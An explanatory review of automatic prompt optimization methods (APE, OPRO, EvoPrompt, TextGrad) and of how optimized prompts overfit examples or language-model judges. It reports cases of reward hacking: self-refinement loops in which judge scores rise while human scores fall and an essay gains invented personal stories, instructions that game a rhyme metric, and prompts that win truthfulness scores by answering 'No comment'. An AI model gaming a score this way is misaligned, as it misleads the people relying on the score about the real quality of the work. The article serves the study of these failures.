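# Overfitting to language-model judges in automatic prompt optimization: the documented cases and the safeguards that followed

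## What is automatic prompt optimization, and what does it mean to overfit a judge?

Automatic prompt optimization is the use of a computer program to write and improve prompts, the instructions that a large language model works from. Two wordings that mean the same thing to a person can lead a model to very different results. Many people still find good wordings by trial and error. A prompt optimizer automates this process by proposing new versions of a prompt, scoring them and keeping the best.

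Scoring a prompt is easy when the task has a list of correct answers. For tasks such as commenting on a contract or replying to a customer, nobody can list the correct answers in advance, so developers often use a second language model, called the judge, to grade the outputs. The optimizer then selects the prompt whose outputs the judge scored highest, which may also be the prompt that does the task best. If the judge's score rises without a matching improvement in the work, the prompt has overfitted the judge.

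### The loop

Ramnath, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization Techniques*, sort the published methods under a five-part framework. The methods vary widely in detail, but the typical cycle runs like this:

1. Someone supplies a starting prompt, which a person or a model has written.
2. A language model proposes variants. It may work from the examples that the current prompt got wrong, from earlier prompts and their scores, or from textual feedback, meaning written criticism of the outputs.
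3. The model that has to do the task runs each variant on a sample of tasks.
4. A metric, the number the optimizer tries to raise, turns the outputs into a score for each variant.
5. The optimizer keeps the variants with the best scores and drops the others.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the scores stop rising or the budget runs out.

*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small example. The researchers split 100, 200 or 300 examples equally between a training set and a validation set. A model read the training examples that the current prompt had failed and wrote revised prompts. The researchers used accuracy on the validation set to choose which revisions to keep. After at most three rounds, they ran the winning prompt on a test set that had not been used in the search.

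A validation set is part of the search because it is used to choose the winning prompt. A held-out set, such as the test set here, is used only after the search has ended.

The best-known frameworks differ mostly in how they produce new candidate prompts. APE, or Automatic Prompt Engineer (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022, *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*), has a model infer candidate instructions from a few worked examples and then filters them by score. OPRO (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *Large Language Models as Optimizers*) shows a model the earlier prompts with their scores and has it propose a better one. *EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) keeps a population of prompts and has a model recombine and mutate them, as in biological evolution. TextGrad (Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2024) has a model criticise an output and then uses the criticism to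 revise the prompt that produced it. DSPy (Khattab and colleagues, 2023) is a programming framework in which a developer writes a metric and a pipeline of model calls, and an optimizer such as GEPA tunes the pipeline's prompts.

### Where the score comes from

A score can come from an answer key, a program or a judge. APE's basic score uses an answer key and is the fraction of examples where the model's output equals the known answer. A program can check things that an exact match can't, such as whether code passes its tests or how many words two passages share. A judge reads the output and gives a grade or a verdict.

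One working system uses all of these. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) reports on prompt-optimization loops that he ran in production, mostly to review contracts and legal compliance. In the compliance work, each record holds a contract clause, a human reviewer's yes-or-no decision on whether the clause breaks the rules, the passage the reviewer flagged, and the reviewer's written reasons. The system's yes or no has to match the reviewer's. A program compares the passage the system extracted with the reviewer's, and passes it if at least half of all the words that appear in either passage appear in both. A language model decides whether the system's reasons mean the same as the reviewer's.

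Some optimizers give the judge correct responses to compare outputs against. *Post-training an LLM for RAG* (2025), a paper on models that answer from retrieved documents, presents a simple optimizer in which a model scores its own outputs from 1 to 5 against correct responses, criticises them, and suggests a new system message (the standing instruction that precedes a user's request). Label-free optimization works without correct responses. *REprompt* (2026) describes an earlier label-free method in which a judge compares the outputs of different prompts in pairs and its verdicts guide the search, with no outside supervision.

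A judge offers a search many more ways to gain points without doing the task better than an answer key or a program would. This is because a judge grades free text, and a prompt can change almost anything about free text, including its length, tone, vocabulary and how confident it sounds. Answer keys and programs also make mistakes. A label can be wrong, and a word-overlap test can fail a good extraction that leaves out boilerplate.

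### Splitting an overstated gain

Much of the literature uses "overfitting" for two problems that need different checks. A little notation separates them.

For a prompt p, V(p) is the mean score that the judge gives p's outputs on the validation set. J(p) is the expected score that the same judge would give p's outputs on new examples of the task. Q(p) is the expected quality of p's outputs on those new examples according to an independent measure, which is one the optimizer never used (human ratings, human labels or a different judge). All three use the same scale, say from 0 to 1. ΔV, ΔJ and ΔQ are the changes in each from the starting prompt to the winning one.

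The optimizer reports ΔV, and the person who will use the prompt cares about ΔQ. The difference between them is the overstated part of the gain. Adding and subtracting ΔJ splits it:

ΔV − ΔQ = (ΔV − ΔJ) + (ΔJ − ΔQ)

The first bracket is data overfitting. The judge stays the same and only the examples change, so any gain lost between V and J was specific to the validation set. Some of that gain is luck, since the top scorer among many candidates on a small set of examples is usually a little worse than its score suggests. Some can be memorisation, if the prompt has come to include details of the examples. The second bracket is judge overfitting. The examples stay the same and the measure changes, so any gain lost between J and Q appears only in the judge's scores.

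Suppose the winning prompt beats the starting prompt by 0.30 on the validation set. On new examples scored by the same judge, its lead shrinks to 0.18, and human raters who read the same new outputs put the lead at 0.02. Data overfitting then accounts for 0.30 − 0.18 = 0.12 of the original lead, and judge overfitting accounts for 0.18 − 0.02 = 0.16. A developer who tested the prompt on a held-out set but kept the same judge would have found the 0.18 lead and concluded that more than half of the improvement was real.

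So a held-out set, the standard protection in machine learning, covers only the first bracket. Wahi makes the same distinction in a second paper, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), which appeared in September 2026. He writes that testing new inputs with the same biased judge can reveal that a prompt has memorised cases, but can miss a shortcut that works on that judge everywhere. Testing the old inputs with a second evaluator can reveal the shortcut but miss the memorisation. A warning rule in his field report illustrates the limit of held-out data. It raises an alarm when the pass rate rises from one round to the next on training cases but not on held-out cases. Where a judge decides what passes, this rule can detect data overfitting, but it gives no warning about a prompt that fools the judge on every input, because both pass rates rise.

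The split is algebraically exact, but applying it to a real experiment takes some care. Researchers have to estimate J from a held-out set, and a small set gives a noisy estimate. The three numbers must also be on the same scale. Wahi warns that the gap between a judge's score and true quality depends on the units, so gaps from unrelated benchmarks are not comparable without calibration. Q is also only as accurate as the measure used for it. Human raters can be wrong, and a different judge may share the first judge's preferences, which would make some of the judge overfitting look like real improvement.

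### Why a search finds the judge's errors

Every judge makes errors, and most of them are harmless to a search. Suppose a judge overrates every prompt by the same constant c, so that its score is J(p) = Q(p) + c, where Q(p) is the prompt's true quality. The constant cancels when one prompt's score is subtracted from another's, so the difference in scores, ΔJ, equals the difference in quality, ΔQ. The ranking of prompts is therefore the same as with a perfect judge, and the optimizer still picks the right one. Wahi uses this case to show that an imperfect score does not by itself produce a decline in quality.

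Random error in a judge's scores shows up as data overfitting instead. If a judge sometimes gives the same answer 0.6 and sometimes 0.8, for reasons unrelated to the answer's content, a prompt can win on the validation set by luck. Its high score will not repeat on new examples.

Judge overfitting requires a judge error that favours a particular behaviour and a prompt that can produce that behaviour. For example, a judge might give slightly too much credit to answers that end with a confident summary. If one of twenty proposed prompts asks for a closing summary, it scores a little higher, so the optimizer keeps it and bases the next round of variants on it. Selecting prompts by score is enough to exploit the error, even if nothing in the optimizer represents or targets it, and each round can exploit it further.

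Wahi's second paper is theoretical and reports no new experiments with language models, but it includes a small exact calculation that shows how much the outcome depends on which outputs the judge scores wrongly. In the calculation, a model can give five outputs, a to e. The table lists how often each occurs at the start, how good it is, and how two faulty judges score it.

| Output | Share at the start | True quality | Judge A's score | Judge B's score |
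|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Judge A overrates outputs d and e, which hardly ever occur. Judge B overrates output a, which is worthless and makes up half of what the model produces. Wahi represents the prompt with a parameter that can shift probability towards either end of the list of outputs, within a limit, and sets it to the value that gives the highest average judge score.

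Average quality starts at 0.31. With judge A, the dial moves towards c, d and e. The judge's average score rises from 0.30 to 0.79 and quality rises to 0.60, so the score gain overstates the real improvement by about 0.20. With judge B, the dial moves towards a. The judge's average score rises from 0.75 to 0.87, but quality falls to 0.04. Quality fell with the smaller score gain and rose with the larger one, so the size of a score gain doesn't show how much of it is real.

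Judge A is also unsafe if the search has more freedom. Wahi calculates what happens when a system draws many outputs and returns the one with the highest score. As the number of draws grows, quality under judge A rises to about 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10, the quality of e, because e nearly always appears among enough draws and always gets the highest score. The example has only five possible outputs, and Wahi states that its numbers are not evidence of how often deployed systems go wrong. It does show that optimizing a prompt can do a lot of harm if the judge overrates something the model already does often, because a small change to the prompt is then enough to exploit the error.

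There is a ceiling on the harm, at least in principle. Let M be the width of the range over which the judge's error (its score minus the true quality) varies from output to output. Let d be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new prompts' outputs, a standard measure of how far the new prompt has shifted the model's behaviour. Translated into the notation used here, an inequality in Wahi's paper reads:

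|ΔJ − ΔQ| ≤ M √(d/2)

A constant error makes both M and judge overfitting zero, which is the harmless case from above. In general, though, the bound offers little reassurance. If both scores lie between 0 and 1, M can be as large as 2. The bound then limits judge overfitting to 0.1 only if d is at most 0.005, which is a very small change in behaviour for a prompt meant to improve results. A limit on the text doesn't control d either, because one added line can change a model's behaviour substantially, while a long addition may change it very little.

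### An earlier demonstration, with essays

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest early evidence that a judge's scores and human scores can diverge in this way even when no model is trained. Reward hacking means raising a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Self-refinement is a loop in which a model drafts a text, a judge criticises and scores the draft, and the model rewrites it.

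The team started with 23 personal essays written by people for college applications. One language model was given separate instructions for two roles. As the author, it rewrote the essay, and as the judge, it gave written feedback and scores from 1 to 10. Both roles used the same human-written rubric, which had separate items for conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style, and an overall score. The loop ran for five rounds. Each role could see either one or three previous rounds, and the researchers tested all four combinations on all 23 essays, producing 92 chains of rewrites for GPT-3.5 and 92 for GPT-4.

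For the independent measure, the researchers recruited 23 annotators, native English speakers with a background in the humanities, and first tested them on essays of known quality. Three annotators rated each essay on the judge's rubric. No annotator saw more than one essay from the same chain, so none could reward an essay just for having changed since the last version. The researchers also used an "offline" judge, which was the same model with the same instructions but did not see the conversation history or influence the rewriting.

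With GPT-3.5, the judge and the humans gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the final round. Human and judge scores agreed strongly only on conventions, where both rose steadily. The human scores for depth, details and style levelled off after one rewrite or fell in the last few. The divergence was milder with GPT-4. The judge's scores were still inflated, but the human scores recovered in the later rounds. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less susceptible, but two models, both now several generations old, are weak evidence for a trend.

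In a sample chain from GPT-4, the original essay was a list of cheerful advice about happiness. The judge's feedback called for personal examples, so the author added a lonely semester at college and a quotation from Seneca, then a best friend called Lisa, a successful lawyer. Nothing in the original essay supports either story. The judge's feedback praised both stories for adding depth, and the item scores rose from mostly 6 to 10 on every item.

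The history mattered more than the model. The offline judge, which graded the essays without that history, gave scores close to the human ones, so GPT-3.5 could grade these essays reasonably well. The gap between judge and humans opened when author and judge saw the same history, and widened when that history grew from one round to three. When they saw different amounts, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The researchers attribute the gap to a model playing both roles in one shared conversation and repeating its writing mistakes when it grades.

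That finding makes it hard to apply the result directly to prompt optimization. Pan and colleagues refined essays one at a time, whereas a prompt optimizer produces an instruction that shapes every later answer. A flaw that would affect one essay can therefore spread to thousands of outputs, though people can also read the prompt and withdraw it. In many prompt optimizers the judge sees each output fresh, as the offline judge did, and the offline judge's scores stayed closer to human opinion. But the experiment did not select essays for high scores from the offline judge, whereas a prompt optimizer selects prompts for high scores from its judge. The experiment shows that feedback from a judge can pull the judge's scores away from human opinion, but not whether selecting prompts by those scores has the same effect.

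In the same year, a different team, Alexander Pan, Jones and colleagues, showed that when a model rewrote tweets for more engagement, the tweets also became more toxic, a side effect on a second goal. Judge overfitting would require the engagement score to have stopped measuring engagement, which the study does not show.

### What counts as a documented case

A story about a prompt that went wrong can involve any of these problems, or several at once. For it to count as a documented case of judge overfitting in prompt optimization, three conditions have to hold:

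1. **A judge supplied the score.** If the optimizer was climbing an answer key or a word-overlap count, a disappointing result is some other failure, however similar it looks.
2. **The search raised that score.** The rise should show on held-out examples as well as on the validation set. If the authors give only the validation score, data overfitting could explain the whole shortfall.
3. **An independent measure did not follow.** It fell, stayed flat, or rose by clearly less than the judge's score on comparable examples. More grades from the same judge cannot meet this condition, no matter how many new examples it reads.

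## What did the papers behind APE, OPRO and EvoPrompt find?

APE, OPRO and EvoPrompt date from 2022 and 2023 and were tested on models that are now several generations old. Most of the evidence in the three papers concerns overfitting to examples, because an answer key or a program nearly always produced the score. The exception is one APE experiment, in which Zhou and colleagues searched for prompts that make a model more truthful, using two fine-tuned language models as judges. The prompts that scored highest for truthfulness mostly got the model to avoid answering.

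### How APE works

APE starts with pairs of inputs and correct outputs, such as "cat" and "cats". A language model reads a few pairs and proposes instructions that could have produced the outputs. One template describes a friend who followed an instruction and wrote these outputs, then ends with "The instruction was" for the model to complete. Another template leaves a blank where the instruction would be, and a model that can fill in missing text supplies it.

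APE then scores each instruction by the share of outputs that match the correct ones. Zhou and colleagues also tried a finer measure, the log of the probability the model assigns to the correct output, but it predicted test accuracy less well on 24 short language tasks, so they kept the share of matches. To save computing, APE tries all candidates on a small sample of examples, drops the weakest, tries the rest on fresh examples, and repeats until only a few remain. It then runs those on the full training set.

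The last stage, resampling, is optional. A model rephrases the best candidates while keeping their meaning, and APE scores the new versions in the same way. The pool improved for about three rounds, but the top instruction tended to stay the same, so APE skips resampling by default and picks the best of about 50 proposals.

APE's search was weak, picking only once from 50 proposals, but it still selected instructions that exploited a scoring flaw in one of the 24 tasks. The task was to write a word that rhymes with the input, and the scoring accepted the input word itself, since every word rhymes with itself. Four of the five instructions APE selected did not mention rhyme. They asked for the input back in capitals or with a capital first letter, and they scored 99% or 100% on test questions. The one instruction that asked for a rhyme scored 55%. When the researchers added worked examples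 with real rhymes to the prompt, the four capitalising instructions fell to between 3% and 39%, while the rhyming one rose to 61%.

Zhou and colleagues write that APE's instructions for the rhyming task "effectively hack the evaluation". This isn't overfitting to the data, because the trick also worked on new questions, or to a judge, because the score came from an answer key. The paper's main reported result is that APE matched or beat human-written instructions on 24 tasks, including rhyming.

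### APE and the "No comment" prompts

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) published *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. They count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always replied "No comment" would get a perfect truthfulness score. They therefore also rate whether an answer is informative, meaning that it reduces the uncertainty the question raises.

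Human rating is expensive, so the TruthfulQA paper introduced GPT-judge, a model that predicts whether an answer is true. It is a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on about 22,000 answers labelled true or false. A second fine-tuned model, which the APE paper calls GPT-info, predicts whether an answer is informative.

For the APE experiment, Zhou and colleagues drew 100 of the questions at random for the search and kept the other 717 for testing. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model tuned to follow instructions, proposed 200 candidate instructions, and the two judges scored the answers each one produced. Using the scores on the search questions, the team picked the ten candidates with the highest share of truthful answers, the ten with the highest share of informative answers, and the ten with the highest share of answers that were both. The table shows the average of the test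 results that the paper lists for each set of ten, along with the result for the "help" prompt, a human-written prompt from the TruthfulQA paper that encourages truthful answers.

| Source of the answers | Who rated them | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten APE instructions picked for truthfulness | Judges | 91% | 29% | 20% |
| Ten APE instructions picked for informativeness | Judges | 65% | 76% | 41% |
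| Ten APE instructions picked for both | Judges | 68% | 74% | 41% |
| "Help" prompt, in the APE paper | Judges | – | – | 30% |
| "Help" prompt with the original GPT-3 | Humans | 58% | 63% | 21% |
| A human participant | Humans | 94% | 93% | 87% |

Zhou and colleagues give the combined figure for the "help" prompt in their text and show the other two only in a chart. The human ratings come from Lin and colleagues, who tested an older model on the full set of questions, so that row is not directly comparable with APE.

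The instructions picked for truthfulness came close to the human participant's 94% by getting the model to say very little. About 71% of the answers were true but uninformative, calculated by subtracting the percentage that were both truthful and informative from the percentage that were truthful. One of the ten instructions told the model to answer each question or say it had no comment. Another barred questions about religion, politics or personal opinion, and scored 95% for truthfulness but 17% for answers that were both truthful and informative.

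GPT-judge correctly passed these answers, because it was meant to detect false statements and "No comment" contains none. Truthfulness alone was the wrong target, since users of a question-answering system also want to learn something. The combined measure gives credit only to answers that are both truthful and informative, so "No comment" scores one for truthfulness but zero overall. On that measure, the instructions optimized for truthfulness alone scored 20%, while the human-written prompt scored 30%.

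Testing on more questions would not have revealed the problem. Zhou and colleagues report that the ten best candidates on the 100 search questions also did well on the 717 test questions, so there was little overfitting to the data. It isn't a clear case of overfitting to the judge either, because human raters would have to find the answers less truthful than GPT-judge did, and under the definition Lin and colleagues use, they would also mark "No comment" as truthful. The case most resembles the tweets that became more toxic as a model rewrote them for engagement. In both, the score measured what it was supposed to measure, but something it left out got worse.

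### Was APE's combined gain real?

The instructions picked for both qualities scored 41% on the combined measure, against 30% for the human-written prompt. This improvement depends entirely on the two judges' ratings, since Zhou and colleagues report no human ratings of the answers. They justify relying on the judges by citing agreement with human raters on more than 90% of answers.

Lin and colleagues report 90% to 96% agreement for GPT-judge on answers from models left out of its training, and 89.5% on the human participant's answers. For the judge of informativeness, they report 86.3% on UnifiedQA, a family of models whose answers look quite different from GPT-3's. The combined score is right only when both judges are right, so its error rate could be higher than either judge's alone.

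More importantly, Lin and colleagues measured this agreement on ordinary answers, before anyone had optimized a prompt against the judges. Errors that fell evenly across prompts would mostly cancel, but errors concentrated on the style of answer that the prompt search favoured could account for much of an 11-point lead. Nothing in the paper suggests that this happened, but the agreement figures can't rule it out. Human ratings of a few hundred answers from each prompt would have largely settled the question.

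The APE paper notes that nobody had chosen the human baseline carefully, and that its scores are not comparable with those on the original benchmark because the instructions were tuned on some of the benchmark's questions. It also notes that the instructions APE found tend to fall at one end or the other of the trade-off between truthfulness and informativeness. Picking directly for the combined measure did not change this much. Five of the ten instructions picked that way also appear in the list picked for informativeness, and the two lists have the same average combined score.

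### How OPRO works

APE's default search discards its scores once it has picked a winner. OPRO feeds the scores back to the model that writes the prompts. At each step, the model reads a text with these parts:

- up to 20 of the best instructions so far, each with its accuracy on the training examples, arranged from worst to best;
- three example questions with their correct answers, which show what the task is;
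- a request for a new instruction that differs from the old ones and scores higher.

The model answers this request eight times, producing eight new instructions. OPRO tests each one on the training examples and adds it to the history with its score. By default this continues for 200 steps, so a full run can test 1,600 instructions. Yang and colleagues found that the search worked better with the best instructions at the end of the history, possibly because language models are more influenced by what comes last. It also worked better when the history included scores than when it showed only the ranking.

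Yang and colleagues call the model that performs the task the "scorer", which can be mistaken for a judge. It only answers the questions, and the score is the share of its answers that match the answer key.

OPRO's best-known result comes from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. With Google's PaLM 2-L answering, the search produced the prompt "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which got 80.2% of the test problems right, compared with 71.8% for the standard human-written phrase, "Let's think step by step". The new prompt also did better on two sets of maths problems that the search had not used, scoring 95.3% against 85.7% on MultiArith and 54.3% against 44.9% on AQuA.

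In the paper, small changes in wording also had large and erratic effects on accuracy. "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5% on GSM8K, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which combines that phrase with the standard one, scored only 49.4%. A search that tests hundreds of wordings on a small sample will therefore find some that happen to suit the sample.

### Do all candidates overfit alike?

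In a short section on overfitting, Yang and colleagues report that training accuracy was often 5 to 20 points higher than test accuracy. They nevertheless set aside no validation set by default and choose the instruction with the highest training accuracy.

They argue that overfitting does less harm when every candidate overfits to a similar extent. If every prompt's training accuracy exceeds its accuracy on new questions by the same amount, that gap cancels when prompts are compared, just as a constant judge error does. Two prompts are ranked wrongly only when the worse one's gap exceeds the better one's by more than the difference in their accuracy on new questions.

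To check for overfitting, the OPRO paper split each task's examples into equal thirds for training, validation and testing, and measured validation accuracy every three steps. In both settings tested, the validation curve rose and fell with the training curve, which shows that the search was finding instructions that worked better on new questions. But the curves are averages over three runs, and they can rise together even if the instruction with the highest training score is not the best one on the validation set.

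The OPRO paper's tables allow a more direct test. They cover 23 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, each with two Google models, PaLM 2-L and text-bison. For each of the 46 combinations of task and model, they list training and test accuracy for the empty starting prompt and for the instruction the search selected. The training sets are small, with 50 examples in most tasks and about 200 left for testing. One combination has to be left out because its published overall accuracy, 73.1%, is lower than both its training accuracy (77.1%) and its test accuracy (84.6%), which is impossible for an average of the two.

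In the other 45 combinations, the selected instruction's training accuracy is on average 8.8 points higher than its test accuracy. The average gap for the empty prompt, which existed before the selection, is 0.2 points. So the candidates overfit to different degrees, with a large b for the selected instruction and almost none for the empty prompt.

Luck alone would tend to produce this. Suppose that many prompts all have a true accuracy of 20%. On 50 examples, chance typically moves each score by about 6 points. If the scores vary independently, the luckiest of several hundred prompts will score around 17 points too high. Real candidates resemble one another, so the effect should be smaller in practice, but it can occur even if no prompt encodes details of the particular examples.

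The selected instructions beat the empty prompt by an average of 22.2 points on the training examples and 13.6 points on the test examples, so about three-fifths of the training gain carried over. Test accuracy rose in 37 of the 45 combinations. In five of the other eight, training accuracy rose while test accuracy fell.

| Task | Model | Training accuracy, before and after | Test accuracy, before and after |
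|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking shuffled objects | PaLM 2-L | 14.0% → 32.0% | 23.5% → 16.5% |
| Web of lies | PaLM 2-L | 54.0% → 62.0% | 54.0% → 52.0% |
| Logical deduction | text-bison | 58.0% → 66.0% | 56.5% → 53.5% |
| Multistep arithmetic | text-bison | 16.0% → 32.0% | 18.5% → 16.5% |
| Web of lies | text-bison | 52.0% → 62.0% | 51.5% → 50.0% |

With 200 test questions, most of these drops are too small to distinguish from chance. The safer conclusion is that scores rose by 8 to 18 points on the training questions but did not improve on new ones.

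In the task with the largest fall in accuracy, the model must work out who holds which ball after seven people have swapped balls several times. The instruction that OPRO selected for PaLM 2-L begins "Claire has the blue ball, Gertrude has the black ball". It reads like a fragment of one puzzle and contains no advice on solving the others. On the same task, "Let's think step by step" scored 58.0% in training and 61.5% on the test. It would have beaten the selected instruction on training accuracy as well as on the test, but the search never found it. The failure is therefore due partly to weak search and partly to overfitting.

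The argument that candidates overfit equally therefore works when their scores differ a lot, as when an empty prompt competes with a useful instruction. It offers less protection near the end of a search, when the leading candidates are only a point or two apart and can differ by more than that in how much they overfit. Yang and colleagues suggest that a larger training set and fewer steps may help. Their GSM8K results fit the first suggestion. "Let's do the math!" scored 78.2% on a training sample of about 260 problems and 76.3% on the test set.

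All of this is data overfitting, since the same answer key marked the training and test questions.

### How EvoPrompt works

In the main experiments, EvoPrompt searches for ten rounds with a population of ten prompts. The first population mixes prompts people wrote with variations a language model produced. Guo and colleagues built two versions, each modelled on an established evolutionary algorithm.

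The genetic version of EvoPrompt picks two parent prompts at random, each with a probability equal to its score divided by the sum of all the scores. A language model combines the parents into one prompt and then changes some of the wording. The algorithm repeats this until it has ten new prompts, pools them with the ten old ones, and keeps the ten with the highest scores. When the scores are close together, all prompts are about equally likely to become parents, so most of the selection happens when the algorithm discards the bottom half of the pool.

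The other version adapts differential evolution, a method for improving lists of numbers. The original method takes three members of the population, a, b and c, and forms a new one as a + F(b − c), where F sets the size of the step. Prompts can't be subtracted, so EvoPrompt asks a language model to do something similar in words:

1. Find the parts in which two randomly chosen prompts differ.
2. Change the wording of those parts only, on the theory that what two surviving prompts share is probably useful.
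3. Work the changed parts into the best prompt found so far.
4. Mix the result with the prompt whose place is at stake.

The new prompt takes that place if it scores higher.

Both versions of EvoPrompt score prompts on a development (validation) set of 200 examples for classification, 100 for writing tasks and 50 for BIG-Bench Hard. They select the prompt with the highest development score, and Guo and colleagues report its score on a separate test set, except for BIG-Bench Hard.

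For classification, the metric is accuracy against known labels. A program scores the two writing tasks by comparing words. For summaries of chat conversations, it computes ROUGE, which counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with one written by a person. For sentence simplification, it computes SARI, which compares the output with the original sentence and several human simplifications, and gives credit for keeping, adding and removing the right words.

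The gains on these measures were modest. With GPT-3.5, the differential version raised the single-word ROUGE score from 43.95 with a human-written prompt to 46.49, and the SARI score from 43.80 to 47.40. These are test-set scores, so the gains are not an artefact of the development examples. They don't show whether readers would prefer the new summaries, because a summary can share more words with the reference without being more accurate or easier to read. Guo and colleagues report no human ratings for either summarization or simplification.

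They do not analyse overfitting either. They plot development-set scores over the rounds, and the curves trend upwards. But the algorithm never replaces a prompt with a lower-scoring one, so the best development score can't fall, even if scores on new examples do.

Guo and colleagues drew the 50 development examples for BIG-Bench Hard from the test set, and they do not mention removing them before the final test. Most of these tasks have 250 examples, so the overlap could be a fifth of the test. If the search overfitted its 50 examples by 8.8 points, the average gap in OPRO's tables, the overlap would add about 1.8 points to the test score. This is probably an overestimate, because EvoPrompt tests far fewer candidates than OPRO and so should overfit less. But it is still large enough to matter when the reported average gains are 2.5 points for the genetic version and 3.5 for the differential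 one.

### How the prompts fared in other teams' tests

The OPRO and EvoPrompt teams both tested APE, and the OPRO team also tested EvoPrompt. Some of the results show a kind of overfitting that testing on held-out questions cannot reveal. APE's best-known prompt begins "Let's work this out in a step by step way". To find it, Zhou and colleagues collected chains of reasoning that had led InstructGPT to correct answers, then searched for the opening words that made those chains most probable. With the new prompt, InstructGPT's accuracy was 43.0% on GSM8K and 82.0% on MultiArith, compared with 40.7% and 78.7% with "Let's think step by step".

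With other models the advantage shrank or reversed. On GSM8K, Yang and colleagues found that APE's prompt scored 58.8% with PaLM 2-L, while the older phrase scored 71.8%. With text-bison, APE's prompt was slightly ahead, at 65.6% against 64.4%. Guo and colleagues found the two phrases practically tied on BIG-Bench Hard with GPT-3.5, with averages of 71.85% and 71.49%.

Zhou and colleagues had already found that instructions selected with InstructGPT worked much less well with the original GPT-3, and vice versa. A prompt can fit the task model as closely as it fits the examples or the judge. Developers who switch models therefore have reason to retest an optimized prompt, even if it passed every earlier check.

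EvoPrompt also had mixed results when another team tested it. Yang and colleagues ran both versions on GSM8K, starting from two generic phrases, and accuracy fell as the search went on. They attribute this to EvoPrompt's reliance on good starting prompts, since the model that writes new prompts is not given examples of the task. On a test of whether sentences about sport are plausible, they started from task-specific instructions, and the differential version did find improvements, though less steadily than OPRO. Guo and colleagues found that EvoPrompt beat APE on the classification tasks, with averages of 76.25% and 77.05% for its two versions against 73.80%. In both comparisons, the team running the test had a competing method of its own and did not use the conditions chosen by the other method's developers.

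### OPRO and EvoPrompt with a judge

The OPRO and EvoPrompt papers contain no documented case of judge overfitting because their experiments didn't use a judge for scoring. The results therefore don't show that the algorithms are safe to use with one. Both algorithms take the score as an external input, so a developer can replace the answer key with a judge without changing the rest of the program. Later label-free optimizers use a judge this way.

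OPRO and EvoPrompt would probably respond differently to a biased judge. EvoPrompt's writing model receives prompts without their scores, so a bias could influence the search only through which prompts survive. OPRO's writing model receives 20 instructions with their scores, in ascending order. If the judge gave higher scores to long or confident answers, the instructions near the end of the list would tend to call for such answers, and the model could extend that pattern. OPRO might therefore exploit the bias in fewer steps than EvoPrompt. This is a prediction from how the algorithms work. Testing it would require running both against the same judge and having people rate the outputs at several points in each run.

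## Does TextGrad write prompts that game the criteria it is given?

TextGrad probably does game its criteria, in the sense that it often writes prompts that are stricter than the task requires. In a March 2026 comparison on 148 instruction-following tasks, a GPT-4.1 judge flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts for gaming the criteria, compared with 37% of a rival method's prompts and 13% of the original prompts. But outputs can meet the criteria even when a prompt is too strict, and nobody checked whether the outputs got worse, so the study is evidence of over-strict prompts but not a documented case of judge overfitting.

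### How TextGrad works

OPRO and EvoPrompt try many prompts and compare their scores. TextGrad takes one prompt and revises it in response to written criticism. Its name comes from an analogy with the training of neural networks, where a gradient is a list of numbers showing how to change each of the network's parameters to reduce its error. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, replace the numbers with sentences. One round goes like this:

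1. The task model answers a question using the current prompt.
2. An evaluator assesses the answer. This can be a judge with written instructions, a program such as a set of unit tests, or a comparison with an answer key.
3. A language model reads the answer and the evaluation, and explains how the answer should change.
4. A language model reads the prompt, the answer and that criticism, and explains how the prompt should change.
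5. A language model rewrites the prompt to take in the criticism.

Suppose a customer service prompt produces a reply that omits the refund deadline, and the judge flags the omission. Step 3 produces a recommendation to add the deadline to the reply. Step 4 turns this into advice that the prompt should require replies to mention any deadline that applies, and step 5 adds that requirement to the prompt. TextGrad usually handles a few questions per round and combines the criticisms so that one rewrite can address them all. In a pipeline of several model calls, it passes the criticism back through each call in turn.

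In the paper's prompt experiments, GPT-3.5 answered the questions and GPT-4o supplied the criticism, over 12 rounds of three questions each. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9% on counting objects, from 72.9% to 81.1% on GSM8K, and from 76.7% to 79.8% on sorting words. An exact match with the answer key determined the first two scores. For word sorting, a language model compared each response with the correct answer. These experiments therefore contain no documented case of judge overfitting, and they provide little evidence about what happens when a judge has no correct answer to compare against.

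### Where the judge's opinion enters

A judge's bias can enter a TextGrad prompt directly through the judge's written criticism, even without a score. If the judge favours replies that end with a summary, it will criticise replies that lack one, and steps 4 and 5 will add a request for a summary to the prompt. In a search that only compares scores, the bias spreads because prompts that exploit it score higher and are selected.

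An answer key limits this but doesn't prevent it. The key shows that an answer was wrong, but a language model still has to decide why and which instruction would have helped.

The judge's opinion can also be useful. In another experiment, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used TextGrad to have GPT-4o criticise and revise its own answers to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. After three revisions and a majority vote across all versions, accuracy was 55%, compared with 51% for ordinary step-by-step answers. The answer key was an independent measure of this improvement because it wasn't used in the revisions. Some of the improvement may have come from the voting, though, and TextGrad was revising individual answers, not a prompt.

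### What the criticism does

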